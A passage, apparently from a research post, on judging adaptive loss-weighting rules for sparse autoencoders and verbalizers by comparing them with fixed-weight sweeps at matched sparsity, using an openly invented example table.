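A model could also ignore the KL penalty, store more information in its code and reconstruct better, while its updates still seemed to match the fixed sum's. For example, if the two weighted gradients are at right angles and the KL gradient is a twentieth as long as the reconstruction gradient, an update without the KL term would still have a cosine of 0.999 with the fixed sum's. The paper doesn't report each model's final KL divergence, which would settle the question.

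The rankings also changed from one experiment to the next. On ImageNet, another adaptive method, UPGrad, improved the FID of an autoencoder with five loss terms from 17.2 to 13.3 but worsened it from 14.7 to 17.1 in a version with three. In an image classification test with 100 classes of very unequal size, giving the classes equal weight raised accuracy from 38.96% to 42.46%. UPGrad then added only 0.42 points, so the choice of what to weight mattered much more than adapting the weights.

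The multi-task results transfer best to pairs such as MSE and KL divergence, which usually decrease together. For these pairs, an automatic weight is a convenience, and a tuned fixed weight will probably do about as well. The results transfer less well to reconstruction and sparsity. In multi-task learning, each loss measures something the researcher wants, so an average over tasks is a sensible score. Even so, Xin and colleagues found that changing the weights in that average changed which adaptive method ranked first. An SAE's L1 penalty is only a proxy for interpretability, and no average of MSE and L0 measures whether the latents are right. The benefit from reduced overfitting also may not transfer to SAEs, since they usually train on hundreds of millions of tokens. That benefit is more plausible for a probe trained on few labels.

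### A test on a sparse autoencoder

A researcher can check an adaptive rule as follows:

1. Train SAEs with several fixed sparsity weights and plot FVE against L0. This traces the front.
2. Train the adaptive version on the same data, with the same number of latents and training steps, and add it to the plot. If the rule has a setting of its own, try several values.
3. Compare the two kinds of SAE at the same L0 or the same FVE, training another fixed-weight SAE if none is close enough.
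4. Repeat the important runs with several random seeds, and tune the learning rate equally well for both methods.
5. Log the raw value of every term, its weight and its share of the gradient throughout training.
6. Score the finished SAEs on a property that no loss term trained.

Sweeps of this kind are already common. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) plots MSE against L0 for a range of L1 weights. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varies the weight on an extra term for pairs of SAEs. That term hardly affected the first SAE in each pair but greatly changed the sparsity of the second, so plotting only the first would have made the weight seem not to matter.

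Varying only the seed is not enough for the fourth step. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three widely spaced learning rates and found that the standard deviation of the best score was six to seven times as large across grids as across seeds.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The concept score is the accuracy of classifiers that each read only one latent, and every figure is an average over three seeds.

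| Run | L0 | FVE | Concept score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, λ = 8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Fixed, λ = 4 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, λ = 2 | 80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, λ = 1 | 130 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Adaptive | 110 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Fixed, λ = 1.3, added for the comparison | 110 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Suppose a researcher who has always used λ = 4 switches to an adaptive rule, and FVE rises from 0.76 to 0.83. The adaptive SAE also uses more latents per token (an L0 of 110 instead of 50). In the training log, its sparsity weight starts at 4 and drifts down to about 1.3. Training with a fixed weight of 1.3 gives the same L0 and an FVE of 0.84. If seeds typically change FVE by 0.01, the two methods are tied, and the apparent gain came entirely from the extra latents.

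Matching on FVE leads to the same conclusion. Between λ = 2 and λ = 1, the fixed-weight front reaches an FVE of 0.83 at an L0 of about 100, which is slightly fewer active latents than the adaptive SAE needs. At matched L0, the adaptive and fixed-weight SAEs have equal concept scores. Both score below the SAE with λ = 4, which reaches 0.79 but had seemed worse than the adaptive SAE.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) applies the same principle to SAE designs. It compares them at equal sparsity and does not count an SAE as equally good if it needs more than ten times as many latents to match AdaptiveK's reconstructions.

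The adaptive rule would have a real advantage if it stayed above the fixed-weight front at matched L0 across seeds. It could also save compute by finding a good weight in one run. In the invented example, it took one run instead of four but ended at an L0 nobody had chosen. A controller with a target L0 of 50 would also need only one run.

Both a term's share of the loss and its share of the gradient are worth recording, since the two can differ as much as they did in *D2ML*. But once an SAE reaches a smooth part of the front, the average weighted gradients at the encoder are equal and opposite for any λ, so a 50% share at the end of training doesn't show that the balance was good. The shares are more informative earlier in training, when they can reveal a term that has almost no effect.

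Another check, from Khosrowshahli and colleagues, is the dot product of one term's weighted gradient with the total gradient. If it is negative, a small plain gradient step raises that term. Two gradients can conflict while both terms still fall. For example, if the angle between them is 120 degrees and their lengths are 2 and 3, their dot products with the total are 1 and 6, so both terms fall. If the shorter gradient instead has a length of 1, its dot product is −0.5 and its term rises. A rising sparsity penalty may be what the researcher wants, since an SAE that starts with too few active latents has to raise L1 to improve.

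For a verbalizer, the sweep varies the weight β on the KL penalty, and the plot shows FVE against the KL divergence from the warmed-up model. All runs should use the same length limit and number of training steps, because longer training changes what the explanations contain. Runs with matched FVE can then be compared on a property that the reward doesn't train, such as the share of claims that the source text supports. If the reward already includes a factuality score, the comparison needs a different property, such as whether readers can use the explanations to predict the target model's behaviour.

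### What to publish with the tool

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a λ of 0.01, which, like AlignSAE's sparsity weight, is smaller than it looks. It multiplies the mean strength of 8,192 latents, so it is equivalent to a weight of about 0.0000012 on the sum of their strengths. The paper reports centring the activations without scaling them, and for that reason evaluates reconstruction by explained variance instead of raw error.

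The effect of a given λ also depends on how the decoder is treated. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) scales every decoder direction to length 1. Karvonen instead multiplied each latent's strength by the sum of the absolute entries of its decoder direction. For a direction of length 1 spread evenly over the 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B activation, that sum is 48, so the same λ would penalize the latent 48 times as much.

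Published results should therefore include the full loss formula, with its sums and averages, and how the activations and decoder were normalized. If the weights changed during training, the results should show them over time alongside the raw losses, not just their final values, because an SAE that was too sparse early on can keep faulty latents after its L0 has recovered.

It should also give the tool's position on the Pareto front, including its L0, FVE and rise in cross-entropy, and the reason for choosing that point. Releasing the other SAEs from the sweep would let people with different needs choose a different one.
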